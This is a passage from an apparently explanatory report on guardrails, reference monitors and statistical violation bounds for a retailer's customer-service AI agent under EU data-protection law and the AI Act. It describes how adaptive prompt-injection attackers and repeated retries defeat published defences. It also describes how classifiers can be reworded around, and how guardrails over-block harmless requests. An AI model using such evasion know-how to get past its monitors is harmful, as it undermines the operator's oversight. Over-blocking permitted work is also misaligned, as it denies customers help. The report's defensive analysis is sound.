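Permitted actions usually far outnumber violations, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many errors. Suppose the retailer's agent takes 100,000 actions a day, five in each of 20,000 conversations, and 100 of those actions break the necessity rule. A guardrail that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of permitted actions misses 5 violations and blocks 1,998 permitted actions. Only 95 of the 2,093 actions it blocks, about one in 22, break the rule. Staff who reviewed these refusals would overturn nearly all of them and might soon stop reading them carefully.

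Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls and the miss rate on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The table applies those rates to the retailer's 100,000 actions.

| Guardrail | Violations missed, of 100 | Permitted actions blocked, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5 | 1,998 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | about 7 | about 8,490 |
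| Auto mode, both stages | 17 | about 400 |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17% figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different, and the rate at any particular shop could differ from that.

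The best threshold depends on what each error costs. In the simplest case, where a refusal does not affect later actions, Ray's analysis gives this condition for blocking:

λp ≥ w(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the action breaks the rule, λ is the harm from a missed violation and w is the harm from a false alarm. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the retailer should block any action for which p is at least about 1%. A refusal that only makes the agent ask the customer a question does little harm, so the retailer can use a low threshold. If the refusal ends the conversation, w is higher and so is the best threshold.

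Ray also proves that, for any given information, each miss rate has a minimum false-alarm rate that no combination of guardrails can beat. The retailer can lower that limit only by supplying better information, such as whether the customer has already passed an age check.

Actual judges can perform much worse than a business would want. Ray had 23 of them score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attacks. At a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold-setting method made every judge block everything. This was largely because each half of the data contained only 17 or 18 attacks, too few to certify a 5% miss rate even for a judge that caught them all. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so a guardrail with more context might do better.

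### AgentPolicyForge

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a trained guardrail enforces a company's policies better than instructions in the agent's prompt. The researchers wrote ten kinds of policy. Four set limits, one each on the time of an operation, how far back its date may be, the amount involved, and the amount allowed without an approval field. A fifth restricts users to their own records. The other five protect particular database tables, account numbers, regions, data fields and yes-or-no settings.

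The researchers built their cases in simulated business applications, each with tools and a resettable database. They started from a template such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500" and attached a program that checks the rule. A language model then wrote a request meant to produce either a violation or a permitted action. The task agent, Claude Sonnet 5, proposed tool calls without having seen the policy, and the researchers ran them. They labelled the call the agent proposed, regardless of what the request was meant to produce. Every violating test case uses a permitted tool, so a guardrail cannot pass by learning which tools are forbidden.

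Each test case needed a definite verdict from the checking program and a language model's label that a human reviewer had approved. The researchers discarded cases that failed review and kept 1,374 of 2,160 candidates. Half of the kept cases were violations. The kept cases included 1,070 from applications similar to those used in training and 304 from less similar ones. A reviewer later judged 100 cases without seeing the labels and agreed with the labels on 98.

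The guardrail was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. The researchers fine-tuned it for ten rounds on equal numbers of violating and permitted calls from 698 separate scenarios, including calls it had previously misjudged. It outputs a level from 0 to 4. Only level 4 blocks a call in the main test, while level 2 is a request for verification. In the table, an attack succeeds if at least one violating call runs. In each pair, the left figure is for the similar applications and the right figure is for the less similar ones.

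| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% / 99.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Guardrail before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Trained guardrail, blocking at level 4 | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |
| Trained guardrail, blocking at level 2 or above | 3.0% / 2.6% | 12.5% / 17.8% |

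Compared with the policy prompt alone, the trained guardrail reduced attack success by 44% (6.6 percentage points) in similar applications and 40% (5.3 points) in the others. About one attack in 12 still succeeded. Training made the guardrail more accurate but also stricter, and it blocked more harmless requests than before. Blocking at level 2 stopped most of the remaining attacks but also blocked between one in eight and one in six harmless requests.

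The comparison with prompting is slightly uneven because an agent with the policy in its prompt could choose a different action, while the guardrail could only allow or block the calls of an agent that had never received the policy. The retailer would probably use both, but the comparison did not test them together.

The training labels, supplied by Claude Sonnet 5, were also imperfect. In the released training records, the checking program classed 1,095 calls as violations, but Claude labelled 180 of them as compliant. Shang and colleagues have not settled all of these disagreements. A second guardrail trained on the checking program's labels let through more attacks, about 11%, but blocked fewer harmless requests.

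The main limitation in applying these results to the necessity rule is that a program can check all ten kinds of policy tested. A reference monitor could enforce them without error once an engineer had encoded them and supplied the right data. Shang and colleagues trained a guardrail because many companies have only written policies, and they did not compare it with complete programmed checks. The guardrail's errors would probably be more common on a rule about necessity, and harder to count, because no program could supply the right answer. On another team's benchmark, it blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 harmless runs, though these averaged about 15 calls each, which left many chances for a false alarm.

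### The trade-off in other tests

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, asked models whether invented cases complied with the GDPR, a task closer to the retailer's problem. Half of the cases were lawful, so guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard 3, a well-known safety classifier from Meta, scored 48%. This is not very surprising, because its developers trained it to detect harmful content, and a polite, harmless-sounding message can still be an unlawful use of data. A model that the researchers trained for the task scored 77%, so it was wrong in nearly one case out of four. Even that score may overstate its accuracy, because the same language model wrote the cases and the reasoning examples used in training.

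Guardrails for robots involve the same trade-off. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., October 2026) tested six guardrails on a simulated household robot, using 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous instructions disguised by five kinds of attack. Without a guardrail, 48% of the attacks led to the harmful outcome. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to check each movement, reduced this to 6%, but it also stopped 91% of the safe instructions. With RoboSafe, the robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. AgentSpec, the rule-based monitor that Kamath and colleagues tested on shop agents, stopped only 3% of the safe instructions, but 36% of the attacks still led to the harmful outcome.

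Giving a guardrail more information can make it miss more attacks. When Wang and colleagues added the robot's camera image to the text of the instruction, Llama Guard missed 54% of attacks instead of 40%, and EMBGuard missed 64% instead of 33%. They suggest that ordinary household scenes obscure the signs of danger in the text. In Ray's theory, extra information never hurts the best possible judge, but a real model may use it badly.

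Error rates also vary widely between products. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that some, including Google's ShieldGemma series, wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested guardrails on tool calls and found that most did well when the user was openly malicious but much worse under prompt injection. Many also flagged harmless calls just because an injection appeared earlier in the conversation. One product review containing an injection could therefore stop the retailer's agent from helping an honest customer.

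### When attackers adapt

The attacks in the *AgentPolicyForge* tests were fixed, whereas a determined attacker would change them to exploit a particular guardrail's weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

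Later tests found smaller increases. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adapted ones, though the researchers measured this on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that tries to determine whether the user's request or untrusted text caused a tool call. An adapting attacker with 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks succeeded on 6.6% of the tasks with a Gemini-based agent and 9.8% with a Llama-based one. Other defences in the same test did much worse. AttriGuard's developers designed the test themselves, so another team might find weaknesses they missed.

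A statistical guarantee based on ordinary use does not survive such attacks unchanged. Ray gives this upper limit on the share of unsafe runs:

δ + H · η

δ is the limit certified on ordinary data, H is the number of steps in a run and η is the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause at one step. With a certified limit of 1%, ten steps and an increase of five percentage points, the limit becomes 51%. Much larger increases are possible. In Ray's test, one fixed change to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

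Attackers can also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer should limit how often a customer can retry after refusals, and perhaps count refusals by account so that starting a new conversation doesn't reset the total.

Developers can repair some weaknesses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude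 models in auto mode. That result provides little evidence about the guardrail, because attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, and the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model.

### Why a second guardrail adds less than it seems

A retailer can stack guardrails to catch more violations, but the benefit is smaller if the guardrails tend to miss the same ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether guardrails' errors are independent, using 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 deserved blocking. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% (10.5% of 10.5%), but they both missed 5.2%.

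Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of violations that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For these two judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Using judges from different companies barely helped, since one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

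If the retailer's guardrails overlapped to the same degree, adding a second one would reduce daily misses from five to about two. If their errors were independent, it would reduce misses to one every four days. A second guardrail could also increase the number of permitted actions blocked from 1,998 to as many as 3,996, because either one can raise a false alarm.

The errors overlap partly because models learn from similar material. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different developers can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and so fail together. For example, if both guardrails learned from text in which shops routinely ask wine buyers for a date of birth, both might approve the request about the broken bottle. Some cases may also be hard for any model given the same text.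 Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on the measure, and could not establish what caused the rest.

Combining different kinds of checks works better. Yang's other layer was a set of 174 text patterns that block matching actions. On its own it missed 13.4% of violations, more than the judges did, but the patterns and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. A guardrail's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

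The pattern layer missed 53% of violations on actions unlike those it was written for. It missed 431 of 558 risky commands collected by another team, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Yang's tests also did not include an adaptive attacker, who could look for actions that every layer allows. The retailer should test the whole stack on its own conversations and count how often all the layers fail together.

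### The case for guardrails

For rules that depend on meaning, the practical alternative to a guardrail is often human review, and people also miss violations. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at stake, and Anthropic sells the product, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes and acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

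A guardrail is a poor substitute for a monitor when a formal rule exists. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, the learned guardrail from *ToolSafe* lowered the share of runs with a forbidden call from 2.0% to 1.6%, which could be due to chance, while LeanGuard lowered it to zero. The retailer should use a monitor for the identity rule and a guardrail only for questions such as whether the agent needs a date of birth or whether a reply contradicts the customer's record.

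Such a guardrail may well count as an appropriate measure under Article 25, which does not seem to require measures to be error-free. No authority or court decision discussed here has tested this argument on a learned guardrail. The retailer would have the strongest case if it could explain its threshold, produce error rates from its own conversations and show what it changed after each serious miss.

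The guardrail also processes personal data, so the necessity rule applies to it. Sending it the customer's whole record with every call would be hard to justify and might not improve its verdicts. When Anthropic also gave its classifier the agent's messages and the tools' results, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

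## Estimating how often an agent breaks a rule, and keeping the estimate valid

No monitor can enforce the accuracy rule, so the retailer needs to know how often its agent breaks it. Testing can put an upper bound on the violation rate, but showing that the rate is very low requires an enormous number of runs. Each bound also applies only to the version of the agent and the population of customers tested.

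### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the retailer runs 3,000 independent simulated conversations, typical of those it expects, and finds no violations. The true rate may still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare failure. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

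(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 runs produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no violations. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 violations in a million runs.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Violations still possible at 20,000 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
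| 300 | 1% | 200 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 a day |
| 3 million | one in a million | one every 50 days |

Three million conversations is 150 days of the shop's traffic. At five cents per simulated conversation, the test would cost 150,000 euros, and the retailer might have to repeat it for each new model. If the test found one violation, the retailer would need about 4.7 million runs to support the same bound.

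The calculation also assumes that the test detects every violation. A program can detect every violation of the identity rule, but a human or a model has to judge each reply for the accuracy rule. If the judge notices only 80% of false statements, 3,000 runs with no detected violations support an upper bound of 0.125%, not 0.1%.

If engineers test several versions of an agent and choose one that passes, they need to test it again on new conversations before they quote a bound for it. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing the 3,000-run test with no violations, so if engineers try 20 such versions, they should expect about one to pass by luck.

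Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as one failure in a billion hours, a target for critical aircraft software. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test a single system. They also showed that an observer who starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees a system run for some time without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run as long again without failing. For the retailer, 3,000 clean conversations would give about an even chance that the next 3,000 are also clean.

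### From one step to a whole conversation

A low risk at each step can add up to a substantial risk over a conversation. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

To keep the risk for the whole conversation at 0.1%, the retailer would have to reduce the risk per step to about one in 50,000.

Steps in the same conversation are rarely independent. An agent that misreads a customer's record at step 10 will probably repeat the mistake at step 12, so violations may cluster in a few conversations. If each step has a 0.1% risk of a violation, the risk of at least one violation in 50 steps could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, depending on how the errors are related. The retailer can avoid this problem by counting whole conversations instead of steps, as long as the conversations do not affect one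 another.

### Predicting a violation from earlier traces

The retailer cannot tell from a single violation rate which conversations are most dangerous. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a run while it is in progress. The monitor uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

An engineer first chooses yes-or-no facts that describe the agent's situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded traces, and estimates each probability as:

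P(next state) = (n + 1) / (N + k)

Here n is the number of times the agent made that move, N is the number of times it left the current state, and k is the number of moves possible from that state. Adding 1 to each count gives every possible move a nonzero probability, even if it doesn't appear in the sample.

The retailer could apply this to false statements about refunds. Suppose customers asked about a pending refund in 40 recorded conversations, and reviewers found false answers from the agent in two. With two possible outcomes, the estimated risk is (2 + 1) / (40 + 2), or about 7.1%. If one in ten conversations about payments includes such a question, the risk at the start of a conversation about payments is about 0.7%. A monitor that required a 95% chance of staying safe would let the conversation begin but intervene when the customer asked about the pending refund. It might show her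 the database entry instead of letting the agent describe it. The monitor would only need to detect the risky situation and would not have to check whether the reply was true.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, 41% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59% of tasks. When the monitor stopped every run with less than a 90% estimated chance of staying safe, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed 10% of tasks. When the monitor instead warned the agent and let it continue, 14% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 48% of tasks.

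They also tested the monitor on a driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a required safety level of 30%, it warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. When the required level was 50%, it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives, and when the level was 70%, it raised them on all safe drives.

The method can come with a formal guarantee on the estimate, called a PAC bound (for "probably approximately correct"). If P is the true probability of staying safe and P̂ is the estimate, the guarantee is:

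Pr(|P̂ − P| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated how many traces are needed to keep the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05). For the strongest version of the guarantee, each household model would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The experiments used 30, so their results show that the monitor can be useful but do not certify its estimates. Even with enough traces, the allowed error would be 100 times as large as a violation rate of 0.1%.

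The guarantee also depends on the engineer's choice of states. The states might not distinguish a customer who asks about a refund for the first time from one who has spent an hour trying to confuse the agent, although the risk is quite different. More traces would not correct this. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not cover a poor choice of states.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

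A probabilistic contract specifies an assumption, a guarantee and how often the guarantee holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one version from Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026). In that version, the contract holds with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps.

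For example, the retailer might state with 95% confidence that, if the payment database is correct, the agent says nothing false about payments in at least 99% of ten-step windows. The 99% is how often the agent complies, and the 95% is how reliable the test was. A 50-step conversation contains five consecutive windows, so up to 5% of such conversations could contain a false statement about payments without breaking the contract.

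Bensalem and colleagues propose enforcing an agent's safety in three layers, each with its own contract. In their example, a robot in a care home has to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it. The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, such as not disturbing people during rest periods. The operational layer checks current conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer limits the robot's movements and the force of its arm.

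Suppose each layer works with probability 0.99. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the events in which each layer fails. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances:

P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03

All three layers therefore work with probability at least 0.97. This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, because any overlap between them only reduces the chance that at least one layer fails. The probability would be 0.99³, or about 0.9703, if the failures were independent, and 0.99 if the layers always failed together.

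The result is much weaker when the layers are less reliable. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the robot's three layers, which give a lower bound of 0.77. They also offer a tighter bound that adds back the chance of two layers failing together, but it is wrong because it doesn't subtract the chance of all three failing. It gives 0.830, which is above the exact value of 0.826 that they calculate from the same figures.

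### Whether a digital agent needs three layers

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no single layer, however well designed, can make a deployed language-model agent safe. They argue that the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The robot's instructions exist before it observes the care home, the state of the corridor becomes known when its sensors detect it, and the robot's path exists only once it moves.

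Part of this argument applies to the retailer. A check on the agent's plan at the start of a conversation cannot detect a refund that a colleague issues five minutes later. But a single monitor can run at every tool call and use the information available at that point. Agent-C, the monitor that Kamath and colleagues built, already combines the company's rules, the history of the run and current facts from the database. Bensalem and colleagues understate what Agent-C does when they classify it as a check on intent alone.

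Their paper anticipates this objection and argues that a single component that runs all the checks in sequence is really three layers with hidden boundaries. That makes the claim very hard to refute, because any single layer that worked would be counted as three.

The functional layer has no clear equivalent in an online shop. The argument for it is that a robot can collide with something even in approved surroundings. The closest parallel for the retailer is a record that changes between the check and the action, and putting the condition in the database command prevents that problem. Bensalem and colleagues also argue that physical actions are irreversible, but only some digital actions are. The retailer can delay an email or reverse a refund, but it can't take back an address that a stranger has already seen.

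The paper therefore does not show that a purely digital agent needs three layers, and it gives no worked example of such an agent. Its point about auditing is more useful. If the retailer keeps the identity check, address check and accuracy guardrail separate, it can measure the failures of each and replace one without retesting everything.

The proofs for reference monitors show that a yes-or-no guarantee for a whole system is well-defined for rules a monitor can express. This contradicts Bensalem and colleagues, who also say that a language model's randomness makes such a guarantee ill-defined.

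### When errors are not independent

Assuming independence makes little difference to the three-layer bound, but it can badly understate risk when one safeguard is supposed to catch another's mistakes. In Yang's tests, for example, the number of violations that both judges missed was nearly five times what it would have been if their errors were independent.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit on risk that holds however the errors are related. In one of their examples, an agent is about to send an outside service text that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a 0.45 probability that the first message contains confidential information and a 0.25 probability that the second does. A monitor that treats anything below 0.5 as harmless would clear both messages and let the agent send the text.

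The monitor should instead calculate the probability that at least one message is confidential. If the messages' confidentiality is independent, that probability is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If they are never both confidential, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A company with a limit of 0.6 would allow the call if it assumed independence, although the true risk could be as high as 0.70.

For longer runs, the software records how each fact depends on earlier ones, using rules in a logic language called Datalog. It then looks for the highest risk consistent with the known probabilities. An exact search soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no facts have about a million possible combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that considers facts only singly and in pairs. The result can be higher than the true worst case but never lower:

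R′ ≤ τ → R ≤ τ

R is the true risk, R′ is the calculated upper limit on R, and τ is the highest risk the company accepts. If the calculated limit is acceptable, so is the true risk. But the monitor may block some actions whose true risk is acceptable.

The method still needs the detectors' error rates, which come from tests. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the calculation for tests with no failures to tests with some. For one failure in 3,000 trials, it gives an upper bound of about 0.16% on the error rate. If the retailer relied on ten detectors, each with a 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound was too low could be as high as 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten bounds together, the retailer would need 99.5% confidence in each.

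The most restrictive assumption is that attackers cannot influence how often the detectors fail. This may be reasonable for a program that reads only the retailer's own records, but not for a classifier that reads messages from strangers. A customer can reword a message until the classifier misses the problem, and the classifier's measured error rate then no longer applies. Differential privacy avoids this weakness because its limit follows from noise that the engineers add, not from a measured error rate.

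### What makes an estimate out of date

A change in who uses the agent can invalidate an estimate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and breaks a rule in 0.01% of ordinary ones and 5% of those in which someone tries to trick it. If people try to trick it in one conversation in 1,000, the overall rate is about 0.015%, or three violations a day. If somebody posts a successful trick online and the share rises to one in 50, the rate becomes about 0.11%, or 22 violations a day.

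The retailer should therefore report separate rates for ordinary use and for attacks, so that it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes. It still cannot measure attacks that nobody has invented yet. New kinds of ordinary use cause a similar problem. Tests in French provide little evidence about customers who write in Polish, as do tests on parcel enquiries about complaints.

A model update changes the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues note that their contracts would keep the same structure after an update, but engineers would have to estimate all the probabilities again from new traces. An update does not affect the proof for the identity rule, because that proof holds whatever the model outputs. A new tool, however, may invalidate the proof even if the probabilities stay the same. For example, a tool that searches invoices may leave the rate of false statements unchanged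 but let the agent reach orders without passing through the monitor.

Memory lets earlier conversations affect later ones. If the retailer tests 3,000 conversations that each start with an empty memory, the result is weak evidence of how an agent with six months of saved notes would behave. An attacker might also plant one false note that affects hundreds of customers. Those conversations would no longer be independent, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

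Standard statistical methods work for separate conversations with a fixed agent and a fixed mix of customers, even though the agent samples tokens at random. Coin tosses are random too, and statisticians can estimate the probability of heads well as long as the coin stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues argue that random token sampling itself makes these methods unsuitable, because the same instruction can lead to different plans, but this seems too pessimistic. The difficulty comes from dependence between steps, shared memory and changes over time.

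### "Substantial modification" under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, also addresses changes that make an earlier assessment unreliable. Companies that supply high-risk systems must assess whether those systems meet the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, logging and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change can require a new assessment.

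Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. In their view, choosing between documented tools or learning from the text of the current session is not a substantial modification if the agent's provider foresaw and tested this behaviour. Updating the agent's weights from customers' conversations may be one. The hardest cases involve gradual drift, as when an agent finds unexpected ways to combine tools or accumulates memories that change what it does.

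Drift is hard to classify because EU product law was designed around separate events. According to Nannini and colleagues, under the European Commission's general guide to product rules, a software update makes a product legally new if three conditions hold: the update changes the product's functions in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and the modified product then goes on the market. An agent that changes a little every day may never have a distinct update to test.

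In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that, under current law, providers cannot put a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. A provider that cannot detect when the agent has moved outside its tested behaviour cannot show that the agent still meets the Act's requirements.

The EU has since postponed the relevant rules. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) reports that Parliament adopted the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.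 The rules for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

The technical standards are also late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Until they are ready, providers have to work out for themselves how much drift is acceptable and how to measure it.

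### Objections to the argument about drift

Because of the postponement, Nannini and colleagues' conclusion now describes a future obligation for high-risk systems, but the delay does not refute their argument. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also says that the amendment only gave the EU more time.

A stronger objection is that the argument depends on the word "untraceable". A provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as tested obviously cannot show that it does, but the argument leaves open how many agents are in that position. An agent with fixed weights, a fixed list of tools and no memory between sessions has few ways to drift, and its random variation is not a change in the system. A provider can choose such a design, though the agent may be less useful.

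It is also unclear whether every change in behaviour counts as a modification. If a new group of customers asks questions that the agent answers badly, the violation rate rises even though nobody has changed the system. If the agent's behaviour changes because notes accumulate in its memory, the provider might argue that it foresaw this and included it in the original assessment. That argument would be convincing only if the provider had tested the agent with realistic memories and set limits on how far its behaviour could change.

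The retailer's agent is probably not high-risk. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring, but not ordinary customer service. Nannini and colleagues also place customer-service agents mainly under the Act's transparency duties and the GDPR. That classification would change if the agent were used in decisions about credit or insurance, such as which customers may pay in instalments. Even without that change, Article 25's continuing duty requires the retailer to know whether its safeguards still work.

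### What versions, logs and new tests can restore

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers regularly save versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies. Providers would then compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment results, investigate any difference above a set limit, and follow a written procedure to decide whether a substantial modification has occurred. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a broader six-phase process, from specification to monitoring, and specify the evidence needed before a project moves to the next phase. They acknowledge that the process has not yet been validated empirically.

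If the retailer saves each version of its agent, it can say exactly which version its estimate describes. If complaints rise after an update, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same conversations. They can also restore the old version while they investigate, if the supplier still offers the model it uses. A contract guaranteeing access to earlier models would therefore be valuable.

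Logs provide evidence from real customers, who may behave differently from simulated ones. Alamdari and colleagues' tools can audit old logs as well as monitor an agent live. In their tests, small models that only labelled individual events, paired with a conventional algorithm, matched or outperformed leading models that judged the logs without the algorithm. This could make it affordable to check every conversation instead of a sample. If the retailer discovered in June that it had forgotten a rule about invoices, it could apply the new rule to the logs from May.

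Counting violations detects drift well only when violations are fairly common. At a rate of 0.1%, the retailer would expect 20 violations a day, so an increase to 40 would be obvious almost immediately if the retailer detected every violation. In a test of 3,000 conversations, the same doubling would raise the expected number from three to six. An unchanged agent would produce six or more in about 8% of such tests, so the result would be ambiguous. At a rate of one in a million, the retailer would expect about seven violations a year and might need a year to notice that the rate had doubled.

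For rare violations, the retailer therefore has to watch for earlier signs of change. It could track how often the monitor blocks a call, how often the agent reads each field, and how many conversations end with a request for a human. A sudden rise in blocked calls would be a good reason to run new tests, though it would not prove that violations had increased.

If staff calculate an ordinary 95% bound every morning and stop as soon as they like the result, the bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues suggest anytime-valid inference, a family of methods whose bounds keep their stated error rate however often people look at the data. These bounds are looser, so the retailer would need more runs to support the same claim.

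Some changes require only a partial retest. After a model update, the retailer should measure again how often the agent breaks the accuracy rule, but for the identity rule it only needs to confirm that the monitor and the paths to the database are unchanged. When the retailer adds a tool, it should check those paths first. It should also keep some test conversations secret from the engineers who adjust the agent's instructions, because they might otherwise improve its test results without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

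### A numerical bound as legal evidence

A bound on the violation rate could help the retailer show that its measures are appropriate under Article 25, since the EDPB already accepts error rates as indicators of effectiveness. But a claim such as "Our agent is 99.9% compliant" would be weak evidence unless the retailer also reported the version tested, the date, the mix of conversations, the method of detecting violations and the level of confidence. Replacing the model after the test would weaken the evidence further.

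The number alone could not settle the question. The retailer would need separate bounds for different harms. A bound would not be very persuasive for the identity rule, because a monitor could have removed that risk. A well-supported bound would be much more persuasive for false statements, because no such check exists for them.

A bound can also be evidence against the retailer. If its own tests allow for 20 false statements a day, the retailer cannot say that it expected none. It would have to show what it did to prevent and correct them.
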